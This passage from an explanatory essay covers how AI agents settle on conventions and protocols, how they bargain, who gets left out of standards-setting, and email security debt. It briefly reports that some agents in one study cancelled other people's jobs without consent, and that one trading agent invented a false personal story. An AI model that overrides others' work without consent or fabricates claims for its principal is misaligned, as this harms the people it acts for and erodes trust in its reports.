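A2A's move to version 1.0 was less tidy. The new version renamed commands and removed the label that told a program what kind of object it was reading. Ghumare warns that this removal affects every program that reads A2A messages. The developer kits include a mode that still handles version 0.3, but the kit for JavaScript, one of the most widely used programming languages, did not reach its full 1.0 release until 22 July, four months after the specification was final. A company with agents written in several languages could therefore run old and new versions side by side for months, with old programs receiving new messages and new programs receiving old ones.

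This can reasonably be called flexibility. MCP's maintainers removed a central feature from a protocol that was already in wide use. Most developers use one of a few kits, so a change to those kits reaches much of the market at once. Unlike the move to IPv6, the move to MCP without sessions also lets a company that runs a server simplify its own equipment as soon as its clients support the new version, without waiting for every other server to change. Much of the benefit therefore arrives early.

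Youth explains at least as much, though. ARPANET, the internet's ancestor, made a bigger change than either of these while it was small. Its first protocol had room for only 256 machines (Huston, 2026, *IPv6*), and its operators replaced it with TCP/IP. The same community has worked on the next replacement for decades and still hasn't finished it. MCP is two years old, and Anthropic counts the July version as its fifth. Monthly downloads had grown fourfold in 2026 by then, so many of its users may have had little old software to convert. The new twelve-month notice period is probably both a courtesy to users and a sign that change is already getting harder.

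A better test will come in the second half of 2027, when the maintainers may start removing the features they have marked for retirement. If many servers still depend on those features, the maintainers will have to either break the servers or keep the features. Browser makers facing the same choice repeatedly chose to keep old features.

Even a good result in 2027 would apply only partly to protocols that agents write. MCP and A2A have maintainers who can announce a new version, publish the kits and set a date, but a protocol that two agents negotiated has no maintainer. Under Agora, an edited document counts as a new protocol, and nobody can retire the old one for its users.

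The restaurant format would be easy to undo at first. If only one supplier requires it, that supplier can add a field for allergy notes, accept both versions for a few months and then drop the old one. Changing the format would be much harder once five suppliers and several hundred restaurants have copied it from each other. A restaurant that adds the field on its own will have its orders rejected, converting them to the old format would remove the note, and nobody has a list of users to notify. The restaurants would have to hope that the largest supplier switched first and kept accepting orders in the old format until the others had switched too.

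## How groups of agents settle on a rule, and how few can change it

Restaurants that copy an order format from each other can end up bound by a rule that nobody chose for the whole group. Researchers have seen this in groups of AI agents that only have to agree on a letter. The groups usually agree quickly, and a few stubborn members can sometimes change the result. Agents do worse when their principals want different things or have to share something scarce.

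### Agreeing on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play the naming game, which Baronchelli and others had already tried with people. Software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from the same list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent can see what happened in its last five pairings. It doesn't know that it belongs to a group, and it earns nothing extra if the whole group agrees.

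Two agents that choose at random from ten letters match one time in ten, so most early pairings fail. Yet groups running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups running Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, took longer. With Llama 3, groups of 200 agreed in about as many rounds as groups of 24.

The winning letter is a convention, an arbitrary choice that each agent sticks to because the others do. It is also binding in practice, since an agent that switches alone will lose points in almost every pairing.

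### How a group gets a preference that its members lack

Some letters won far more often than others, though each would win about equally often if agents treated them all alike. This is clearest when agents can choose only Q or M. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is within the range of chance. But all 40 groups of these agents settled on M, as did all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents and 36 of the 40 Llama 2 groups. The evidence for Claude is weaker. 26 of its 40 groups settled on M, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

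To find the cause, Flint Ashery and colleagues measured what a Llama 3.1 agent chooses after each possible history. The agent usually copies its latest partner's choice, but it copies one letter more often than the other.

| The agent's history | Copies its latest partner if that partner chose M | Copies its latest partner if that partner chose Q |
|---|---|---|
| One match | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| One mismatch | 95.1% | 99.5% |
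| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |

The largest difference is in the last row, where the agents have tried each letter once and failed both times. If the latest partner chose M, the agent nearly always chooses M next, but if the partner chose Q, it chooses Q less than half the time. The two histories are identical except that the letters are swapped, so an agent that treated the letters alike would copy its partner equally often in both cases.

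In their third pairing, agents choose M 56.3% of the time, averaged over all histories of the first two. Other agents then meet M more often, succeed with it more often and keep using it, so M's lead grows until everyone uses it.

A developer who tested one fresh agent would have found no preference. A second test after one pairing would have shown a very slight preference for Q, the letter that always lost. Flint Ashery and colleagues therefore argue that developers need to test groups of agents as well as single ones.

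### How few agents can overturn a settled name

The researchers then tested how firmly groups hold to a convention. To groups that had already agreed on a letter, they added a committed minority, members who always choose the other letter. The table gives the size of the smallest minority that changed the whole group's choice.

| Model | Group size | Needed to replace M | Needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
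| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The share of agents needed to change a group's rule ranged from 2% to a majority of 67%, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any agents pushing them to. In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. The 2% figure is less certain than the others because it comes from three runs instead of ten, and from agents that remembered only three pairings.

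Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) later found even larger differences within a single model. In *Indirect tipping*, they simulated very large groups using four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In groups that ran on a DeepSeek model, 3% of members could replace one name with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. A group that resists a direct change can also switch in stages, by moving to a third name first, although this rarely takes less effort overall. How secure a convention is therefore depends on what might replace it.

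These findings are worrying if an attacker can run many agents, but people could use the same effect to repair a bad rule. If a few suppliers always used a format with a field for allergy notes, other agents might adopt it. We can't tell from the experiments how many suppliers it would take, and a real format would also be harder to change because switching takes time and money.

### Other models, loaded words and mixed groups

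The original experiment is limited because the letters were equally good, each group ran on a single model, the pairing was random, and all four models are now more than two years old. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the models might have read about the naming game in training and be reproducing its known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) pointed to the groups' uneven choice of names. The researchers had also repeated the experiment with reworded instructions and random strings in place of letters, and groups still favoured one string over the other. Training on papers about the game might explain why the groups agreed, but it could not explain which random string they favoured.

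An independent test supports the main result. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game on twelve open-weight models, and ten formed conventions. Bin Tareaf attributes this largely to the agents' shared preference for certain names, which makes the result less impressive because copies of one model are likely to have similar preferences. Showing each agent the names in a different order slowed agreement, but with seven of the eight models tested this way, the agents still agreed every time.

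If the same is true of protocols, two agents running on the same model may agree on a format quickly because each would have guessed it anyway, but then neither would be much of a check on the other.

Agreement could also break down when only the format of the persona description changed. Phi-3 agents formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described their persona, and in none when a table gave the same description. The effect of committed minorities again varied widely between models. A minority of 20% was enough to change the convention in two of the nine models tested, 30% in another two, and 40% in three more. In the remaining two, the convention survived even a 40% minority, the largest that Bin Tareaf tried.

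Groups of agents also develop preferences between words with social meaning. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how four models respond to every possible history and used the results to simulate groups of many sizes. Single agents in all four models had almost no preference between "her" and "his", but in groups of 24, Qwen and Phi agents tended to settle on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

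Larger groups were also more predictable. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" chose "African" 63% of the time at the smallest size shown and every time at the largest. A company that tests twenty agents might therefore see a mix of outcomes and not learn that thousands of agents would always reach the same one. But the agents still earned the same points whichever word won.

Real markets mix models from several developers. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested mixed groups with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5. Each model in a group started with its own meaningless label, and the agents earned no points. At each step, one agent stated a label and another added it to its memory of the last 20 labels it had heard.

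In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often. When only two models from a family competed in equal numbers, the larger one's label won 67% of the time for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. Three models of similar size from different families did about equally well, so the advantage seems to come from a large gap in ability.

Minegishi and colleagues think stronger models' labels win because those models repeat the most common label in their memory more consistently, while weaker models vary more and shift towards the labels they encounter. They give each model a strength, *w*, and a label spreads faster when its share of use multiplied by *w* is higher. For Gemma 4, *w* is 3.44 for the largest model and 2.52 for the smallest. If only those two models competed, their labels would balance when 3.44*x* = 2.52(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share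 using the larger model's label. The larger model's label would therefore tend to win from any share above about 42%, although chance could still reverse the result.

The winning label was no better than the others. If formats spread the same way, the company with the strongest model could set the format for everyone else without having designed a better one.

Agents in a market don't meet at random. A large supplier's agent may deal with hundreds of restaurants whose agents never deal with each other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) ran the naming game on structured networks and concluded that the pattern of contacts affects both how a group agrees and how vulnerable it is.

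### Bargaining and bidding

In the naming game, both agents gain from any match, but a restaurant and its supplier want partly different things. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested whether agents with partly different interests find a deal that suits both, using message formats designed to travel inside A2A. Two agents had to divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other valued them the opposite way. Giving each agent all of the good it values more is worth 400 in total. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but is worth only 300, or 75% of the best total.

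Agents that negotiated in free text reached deals worth 75% to 76% of the best possible total on average, about what an even split would give. A fixed format for offers raised this to 84% for Llama 4 Scout but left the smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 76%. Software that checked each message before delivery made the results more consistent but didn't change the averages much. The best average captured only about a third of the possible gain over an even split. Since at least 90% of the negotiations ended in a deal, a company that only counted deals would have thought its agents were doing well.

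A second test used an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, an agent can't gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to it. The agent that valued the item most won all 60 auctions. Running on Llama 4 Scout, it bid its exact value, 90, every time. Running on Llama 3.1 8B, it did so in only one of 30 auctions, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. An agent that bids 100 for something worth 90 will overpay if a rival bids 95. A company that replaces one model with another could change how its agent bargains without changing the protocol.

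In a third test, three agents had to divide five tasks, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. That result is weak evidence about agents in general, since all three had to accept an identical division within six rounds and the test had design flaws. Both models are small and well behind current ones, and no negotiation paired different models. Current agents would probably find better deals, but the auction shows why someone would need to check more than whether they reached a deal.

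### Sharing a budget, a calendar or a dinner order

Stronger models also have trouble when they act for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 77 scenarios. It compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each person had a separate agent. In the main version of the teams, agents could message each other.

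| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% / 12% | 64% / 32% |
| Time to test and merge code before a release | Value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 81% / 78% | 92% / 93% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% / 65% | 84% / 74% |

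In a fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one person had a particular request, sometimes for medical reasons. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The agents could have agreed on a simple rule, such as doing the most valuable work first, but they seldom followed one. When they merged code, they put only 19% to 49% of pairs in order of value, while a random order would get about half right. In the computing task, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

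GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a high total score can hide the fact that some agents overrode others.

Letting agents message each other didn't reliably help. In the computing task, Opus 5 teams that couldn't exchange messages reached only 7% of the best possible value. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams without messages did better than those with them, partly because all the agents could read shared patient notes. In the group orders, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of cases.

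Paliskara and colleagues found fixes for each setting:

- **Code.** They told the agents the release manager's order of priority, put one agent in charge and had it announce which item to drop. Teams then reached 97% of the best possible value.
- **Clinic.** They told agents to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from relatives and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5.
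- **Group orders.** They blocked each order until the agent placing it had read its messages. When they reran failed cases this way, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.

In the first two settings the teams beat the coordinator, but the coordinator had not received the same extra instructions. The researchers designed the fixes after studying the failures, so they might help less elsewhere. Still, the agents could evidently follow a good rule once a person supplied it, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in settling on one themselves.

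### When agents agree too much

A tendency to agree does harm when a problem requires agents to make different choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents a job to complete on one of two servers. The larger server had failed and then recovered, but the official status report still listed it as down. When nine jobs remained, the experimenters showed every agent a record of a successful request to the larger server, which could complete six more jobs. The smaller server could complete two.

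When the agents knew that a recovery would last, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose the larger server in all 24 runs. Three failed each time, while the smaller server stood idle. Any single agent that switched to the smaller server would have been certain to succeed, compared with a two-in-three chance at the larger one. All five models tested left some capacity unused, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, helped GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread out.

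Quick agreement is therefore poor evidence that a rule is good. Agents can probably be trusted to settle details where any shared choice will do, such as whether the item code or the quantity comes first in an order. They are less reliable when the choice decides who gets what, and they do better if people set the priorities and check the outcome. The allergy field is one of these harder choices, because leaving it out makes every order slightly shorter for the two agents but puts the risk on a diner outside the negotiation.

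## Who is left out when standards are set

A diner with an allergy has no part in a negotiation between a restaurant's agent and a supplier's agent. Human standards bodies are more open in principle, since anyone can join an IETF mailing list and object to a draft. But most participants work for companies, very few come from Africa or Latin America, and objectors can still lose to the companies that build the software.

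### Who writes the standards

About 12% of the people who wrote RFCs in 2020 worked for Cisco, 7% for Huawei and 4% for Google, according to *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021). The ten best-represented employers accounted for 35% of authors, up from 26% in 2001. Around 30% of each year's authors had never written an RFC before. But *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025), which followed participants up to 2023, found that the variety of organisations represented grew at first, then levelled off or shrank.

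The regional split depends on who is counted. The table compares the survey figures in the IETF's snapshot of 2025 with the IETF's statistics on draft authors and McQuistin and colleagues' figures for RFCs.

| Region | Survey respondents, 2025 | Authors of Internet-Drafts | RFC authors, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 36% | 33% | 44% |
| Europe | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Asia | 11% | 37% | 14% |
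| Africa | 3.2% | 0.6% | about 0.5% |
| Latin America (authors: South America only) | 3.1% | 0.7% | about 0.5% |

Asia's share of draft authors is more than three times its share of survey respondents, so the survey probably misses many engineers in Asia. The draft figures are rough too, because many drafts give no address and an author with addresses in two regions counts in both. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but supplies less than 1% of authors by either measure.

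Women made up 9.8% of regular participants in the 2025 survey, up from 5.4% a year earlier (IETF, 2026). The survey went to 50,000 addresses and answers came from only about 3% of them, so some of that rise may be chance. In the previous year's survey, women rated their opportunity to share their views lower than men did (IETF, 2025).

Participation in the W3C is more concentrated. Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025), in *Who shapes Web standards?*, counted organisations' representatives in its groups in mid-2024. Some groups, including all those that write standards, are open only to members, staff and invited experts. In these groups, half of the representatives came from 20 of 397 organisations. Google had the most representatives overall, with 693, and the four best-represented organisations all make major browsers. Organisations headquartered in the United States supplied 66% of members'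 representatives. Participation was much more even in the groups that anyone can join, and Xavier and colleagues suspect that the membership fee explains part of the difference.

### How an open process keeps people out

The IETF charges no membership fee, but regular participants spend a median of six hours a week on its work, or about 300 hours a year. A café owner would have to give up nearly eight working weeks a year, whereas a company can pay an engineer to take part. Of the survey respondents, 64% are corporate employees. Every type of participant named the time needed to read emails and documents as the main obstacle. The earlier survey also suggested that people need 15 to 20 years of participation before they feel they understand the IETF's procedures well.

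Research ICT Africa's *Mapping African digital infrastructures part 3* (2022) points out that all IETF discussion takes place in English, mostly American English, and that others can find it hard to debate very specialised subjects in it. Attoumani Mohamed's *Mapping the Gap* lists travel costs, visas and a lack of awareness of the IETF in African universities and governments as further barriers to participation. The IETF has never met in Africa, according to a draft on inclusion circulated at the IETF.

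Distance and money affect who attends. Silva, Silva and colleagues compiled attendance lists from almost every IETF meeting since the first for *Global Standards, Local Voices*. In-person attendance by Brazilians peaked at 23, at the meeting in Buenos Aires. At a later meeting in Montreal, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee supported 18 of the 25 Brazilians who took part.

Defenders of the IETF can answer that nobody has to travel. In 2025, 43% of meeting registrations were remote, and the IETF waives the fee for remote participants who ask. Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy* reports that nearly 40% of published standards have authors who never attended in person. Those authors may still have had co-authors or employers whom the working group already knew. Survey respondents mostly agreed that working groups address all reasonable technical concerns, rating this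 3.93 out of 5. But the survey went only to people on IETF mailing lists, so its results don't cover concerns that nobody was there to raise.

Including more people in standard-setting would help only if the participants decide the outcome, and three disputes at the W3C suggest that they often don't.

### Copy protection in browsers

In the early 2010s, browsers usually relied on plug-ins such as Microsoft's Silverlight to play commercial films and enforce the studios' copy protection. In 2012 employees of Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which would let browsers play protected films without plug-ins. EME connects a web page to a decryption module, a sealed piece of software in the browser. The module requests a licence, the page fetches it from the film service, and the module unlocks the film. The W3C standardised only the connection between the page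 and the module. Google, Microsoft and Apple own the main modules, so a new browser generally needs permission from one of them to play films from the big services.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined the W3C in 2013 and objected. Its main concern was a 1998 US law that forbids breaking copy protection, often even for a lawful purpose. A researcher who looked for security holes in a module or a volunteer who adapted films for colour-blind viewers might be sued. The EFF offered to drop its opposition if W3C members promised to use such laws only against people who had also broken another law.

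The members never agreed to that promise. Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's director, overruled the objections in July 2017. The EFF then forced a membership vote, the first such appeal in the W3C's history, and 108 organisations voted for EME, 57 voted against and 20 abstained. The W3C published the standard in September, and the EFF resigned the same day.

Berners-Lee's defence was that studios would insist on copy protection whatever the W3C did. Without EME, they would keep using plug-ins or move their films into apps, and either could collect more information about viewers than a module confined by the browser. He was probably right about the studios. The main browsers already supported EME by the time of the vote. Even Mozilla, which disliked EME, supported it in Firefox because it feared losing users who wanted to watch Netflix. But his defence doesn't address the EFF's compromise, which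 would have left EME in place and asked only for a promise about lawsuits.

### A privacy signal that advertisers ignored

Do Not Track was much simpler technology. When a user turned on the setting, the browser added a short line to every request asking the website not to track that user. Firefox introduced the setting in 2011, and the W3C formed a group that year to decide how websites had to respond.

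Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data on people's browsing across sites. Advertising companies wanted to keep collecting much of it for purposes such as measuring their audience, and to give up only some uses, such as choosing advertisements to match a person's history. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of US trade associations, said its members would honour an opt-out signal sent by a browser setting. A few months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that they would not honour a default, because it was Microsoft's choice rather than the user's.

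The alliance left the W3C group in September 2013. The group went on to finish a technical description of the signal, but few websites acted on the signal. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work, and Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards. By then the signal could even harm privacy, because websites could use it to help tell visitors apart.

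Advertisers had a fair point about the default, since the W3C's own draft required the signal to reflect a user's choice. In the W3C's defence, it has no power to make a website obey, and a definition weak enough for advertisers to accept might have misled people about how much privacy they had. The signal lacked legal force, which a similar one, Global Privacy Control, has in California. In 2022 the state's attorney general announced a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, partly over its failure to act on Global Privacy Control signals.

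### How browser makers took over HTML

In the early 2000s the W3C wanted to replace HTML with a stricter language. Under the strict rules a browser would refuse to show a page that contained an error, and most pages contained errors. The planned XHTML 2 would also have been incompatible with existing pages. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed to extend HTML instead, but lost a straw poll. People from Mozilla, Opera and Apple then set up their own group, the WHATWG, and began writing the extension.

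In 2007 the W3C adopted the WHATWG's text as the starting point for HTML5, and in 2009 it gave up on XHTML 2. The two organisations later published competing versions of HTML, until the W3C agreed in May 2019 to stop publishing its own and endorse the WHATWG's. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla govern the WHATWG, and a new feature normally needs support from at least two makers of browser engines.

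Some accessibility specialists lost out in this process. They wanted to keep longdesc, an HTML feature that links a chart or other complex image to a full description for blind readers. The WHATWG had dropped it because few web authors used it and many of those who did used it wrongly. The W3C published it as a separate standard in 2015 but could not make browsers support it well, and the WHATWG still tells web authors not to use it.

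The browser makers' case is stronger here than in the other two disputes. XHTML 2 might well have become another OSI, a careful official design that nobody used. The WHATWG also described exactly how browsers should handle broken pages, which browsers had previously handled differently. This made it easier to build a new browser that showed the existing web correctly. Anyone can comment on a WHATWG standard without paying, whereas full participation in a W3C working group usually requires a member's fee or an invitation.

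### Why implementers usually win

A standard has no effect until software follows it. Implementers can block a rule by ignoring it, as advertisers did with Do Not Track. They can also put a rule into use before anyone approves it, as browser makers did with EME. Even if the 57 organisations that opposed EME had won the vote, people would still have watched Netflix through it the next day. Users have much weaker options. People who disliked EME could stop watching films in a browser, and people tracked by advertisers often didn't know which companies were tracking them.

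The same thing happens at the IETF. Welzl, Oepen and colleagues, in *Collaboration in the IETF*, note that Google deployed two major protocols, SPDY (which became HTTP/2) and QUIC, before bringing them there. They ask whether collaboration is still real when a large company will "shoot first, discuss later". Google controls a popular browser and some of the busiest websites, so it could run a new protocol at both ends without asking anyone. But the IETF spent five years on QUIC and made large changes, including replacing Google's encryption scheme with TLS 1.3. An implementer that wants others to adopt its protocol has some reason to listen to their objections.

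A standards body has less reason to listen to people who will never implement its standards. Everyone who presented the case for agentproto in Vienna worked for a large technology or telecoms company. The business traveller in their example would have had a lot to say about who pays when the wrong booking is cancelled, even if they could have added little to a debate about session layers.

### Whom agents could leave out

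When agents write a protocol, the same party can both write and implement it. The supplier's agent helps write the short order format and also controls which orders the supplier accepts. It doesn't need to persuade a committee, and a few agents that never change their position can sometimes shift a whole group's convention. The EFF lost its argument over EME, but it got a hearing, a vote and a public record, none of which the café would get.

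A café whose owner orders by telephone is even worse off. An agent can comply with a format it had no say in, but a person without an agent can't. The supplier also has an incentive to stop taking telephone orders, because answering the telephone costs it far more than having a model read an order in English. As more customers use agents, the cost of keeping staff to answer is spread over fewer telephone orders.

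The diner with an allergy neither buys from the supplier nor uses the format, much as the people advertisers track are usually not the advertisers' clients. The supplier learns of the diner's interests only if the restaurant's agent raises them. Even people with their own agents can lose out this way, as some did in the group food orders in *Worse Together*.

Some of the rules that matter most to outsiders are still open. In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, Edwards (2026) compared agent protocols by downloads and development activity and concluded that the market has largely settled on A2A and MCP for communication and access to tools, but has no clear winner among the ways to prove whom an agent acts for and what that person has authorised. Edwards runs companies that work on this problem and so has an interest in calling it unsolved, but the comparison suggests where outsiders could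 still influence a design before implementers fix it.

### What a weaker agent loses

People whose agents are weaker than the other side's are the easiest group to study, because researchers can have two models bargain and then swap them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded on the company's chat system without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times, twice with every agent using Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, and twice with each person having an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead.

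For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost the person it represented 12% to 13% of a typical sale. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents.

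The people with weaker agents didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no reliable difference, so people couldn't make up for a weak model with better instructions. The participants had agreed to take part and were trading with colleagues at one company, so the gap could be different among strangers with more at stake.

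*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a larger gap in simulated supply chains, a setting closer to the restaurant's.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller earned | Buyer earned | Weaker model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 | 45% |

The two sides together earned about $1,500 whichever model was selling. The stronger model therefore took a larger share of the same total, and the weaker one did worse in both roles. Earnings also differed between models from different developers. When Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max traded with each other, Gemini earned $587 as the seller and Qwen only $315.

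Older models showed a similar pattern. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models won bigger discounts as buyers and kept more profit as sellers. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 always buying, the price reduction differed by up to 14.9% depending on which model was selling. If that holds in real markets, a small shop that sells through a cheap agent is at a greater disadvantage than a customer who buys through one. Size doesn't fully determine the results, though. In the simulated house sales of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the very small GPT-4.1-nano often captured the whole surplus as a seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even when the scenario favoured it.

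These experiments all involve sales, and bargaining over a protocol could turn out differently. Both agents often gain from a shorter format and may not care much about its details. But the format also determines who converts units, who pays when an order is unclear and how late a customer may cancel. A bad cancellation rule affects the weaker side for longer than a bad price on a single sale, because the rule applies to every later order. A published standard gives weak agents some protection, because they get the same terms as everyone else without bargaining. However, strong parties may have written those terms, and competition law only sometimes prevents that.

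### Whether agents could bring more people in

Agents might also help excluded people take part. The amount of reading, the use of English and complicated procedures keep people out of the IETF, and language models are good at summarising, translating and explaining. An agent could read every draft on food ordering, tell the café owner which one leaves out allergy notes, and turn the owner's complaint into a technical objection.

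*Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) describes how one participant uses an AI assistant to follow and contribute to standards discussions. Chong Feng, who takes part in several IETF working groups and is not a native English speaker, wrote it with Stephen Farrell after a disagreement on a mailing list. Feng's assistant scans the mail and picks out discussions that seem relevant. Feng reads the original messages, decides what to say, and has the assistant draft it in English. Feng then checks whether the draft means what Feng intended, sometimes over several rounds, because the assistant tends to hedge where Feng had taken a clear position.

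Farrell's half of the document explains why this may not get Feng a hearing. Readers can often tell that a model wrote a message, but not how much thought a person put into it. Farrell argues that the only rational response to a message that seems mostly written by a model is to ignore it like spam. He accepts that translation could open the IETF to many capable engineers who struggle with English. The two authors still disagree about whether it would be better or worse if readers could no longer spot AI text.

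Ignoring messages written with a model would hurt the people whom these tools could help most. A well-known engineer with good English can do without a model, and colleagues will read whatever that engineer sends. A newcomer from Madagascar who relies on one may look just like the many people who now waste the group's time. In February 2026 Nick Hilliard told other participants that a couple of working groups had been receiving "AI slop", badly reasoned emails that looked like pasted output from a model. Kathleen (2026), a participant who teaches, replied that reading such text usually takes longer than producing it if the sender hasn't read it first. Another participant, rsk, compared the situation to the early days of spam. Participants may also come to expect each other to use these tools, which would further disadvantage people who can't afford good ones.

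An agent that attends in someone's place, instead of helping that person to write, would need to know what the person wants. In *Project Deal*, agents worked from interviews of less than ten minutes, and most participants said they would do it again. But one agent bought the person it represented a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and another invented a story about moving into a new home. A false anecdote does little harm when two colleagues are arranging to share a dog for the day. In a working group, an agent that invented the needs of café owners could lead engineers to design for needs those owners don't have.

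So far, the evidence that AI widens participation in standards consists mainly of accounts like Feng's. A better test would compare newcomers who use AI with newcomers who don't, by how often a working group answers their objections and how often it changes a draft as a result.

Even a good result would solve only part of the problem. Agents can help people read, write and follow procedures, and coding agents can build a trial implementation cheaply, which should carry some weight in a body that values running code. But the browser makers prevailed because hundreds of millions of people used their browsers, and a trial implementation has no users. A café owner with an excellent agent could argue for allergy notes as well as any engineer, but the supplier could still refuse orders that contain them.

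## Would agents' protocols repeat the security failures of earlier standards?

The restaurant's and supplier's agents shortened their order format by leaving out what both already knew, including who was ordering, so an order doesn't prove who sent it. That was harmless while one restaurant ordered over one connection. Once several hundred restaurants have copied the format and orders pass through marketplaces, a stranger could order fifty crates of fish in a restaurant's name.

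The supplier could require a signature on every order, but it would then turn away restaurants whose agents can't sign. If it accepts unsigned orders too for a while, a forger can leave the signature off. This is security debt, a weakness already in a protocol when people adopt it, which they must later fix or live with. It is hardest to fix when a remedy does little until nearly everyone has installed it. The two best-known cases are email and internet routing.

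### Why email accepts forged senders

SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, dates from 1982, when the network connected a few hundred computers. The sending server states who the message is from, and SMTP gives the receiving server no way to check. The designers weren't expecting abuse. CircleID's *Root of All Email* (2008) reports that the first version could also put a message directly on the screen of any logged-in user, which would have been useful to spammers.

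By the time forged senders had become a serious problem in email, a compulsory check would have cut off every server that lacked it. Engineers therefore added optional checks in separate documents. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), a revision of the SMTP email standard, has a section on spoofing, but SMTP itself still doesn't verify the sender.

The three main additions are SPF, DKIM and DMARC. SPF, from 2006, lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send mail for that domain (such as example.com). DKIM, from 2007, has the sending server sign each message with a private key, and receivers check the signature with a public key that the domain publishes. DMARC links these checks to the sender address the reader sees and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail. Its first specification came out in 2015 as an informational document, according to EmailKarma's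 *Preparing Your DMARC Records for DMARCbis*. DMARC reached the IETF's standards track on 20 May 2026, as *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports, 44 years after SMTP.

In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin measured how widely these additions had spread among the million most popular domains by July 2026.

| What the domain does | Number of domains |
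|---|---|
| Receives email | about 659,000 |
| Publishes an SPF list | about 618,000 |
| Publishes a DMARC record | 458,467 |
| Asks receivers to act on every message that fails DMARC | about 215,000 |

More than half of the DMARC records set a policy of taking no action against mail that fails the check. Google and Yahoo began requiring a record from bulk senders in 2024, and many domains published only the minimum. The share that enforces DMARC fell by 0.44 percentage points in the month before the count. Owners have some reason to hesitate, because a company that enforces DMARC before listing every contractor that sends its newsletters will lose some of its own mail.

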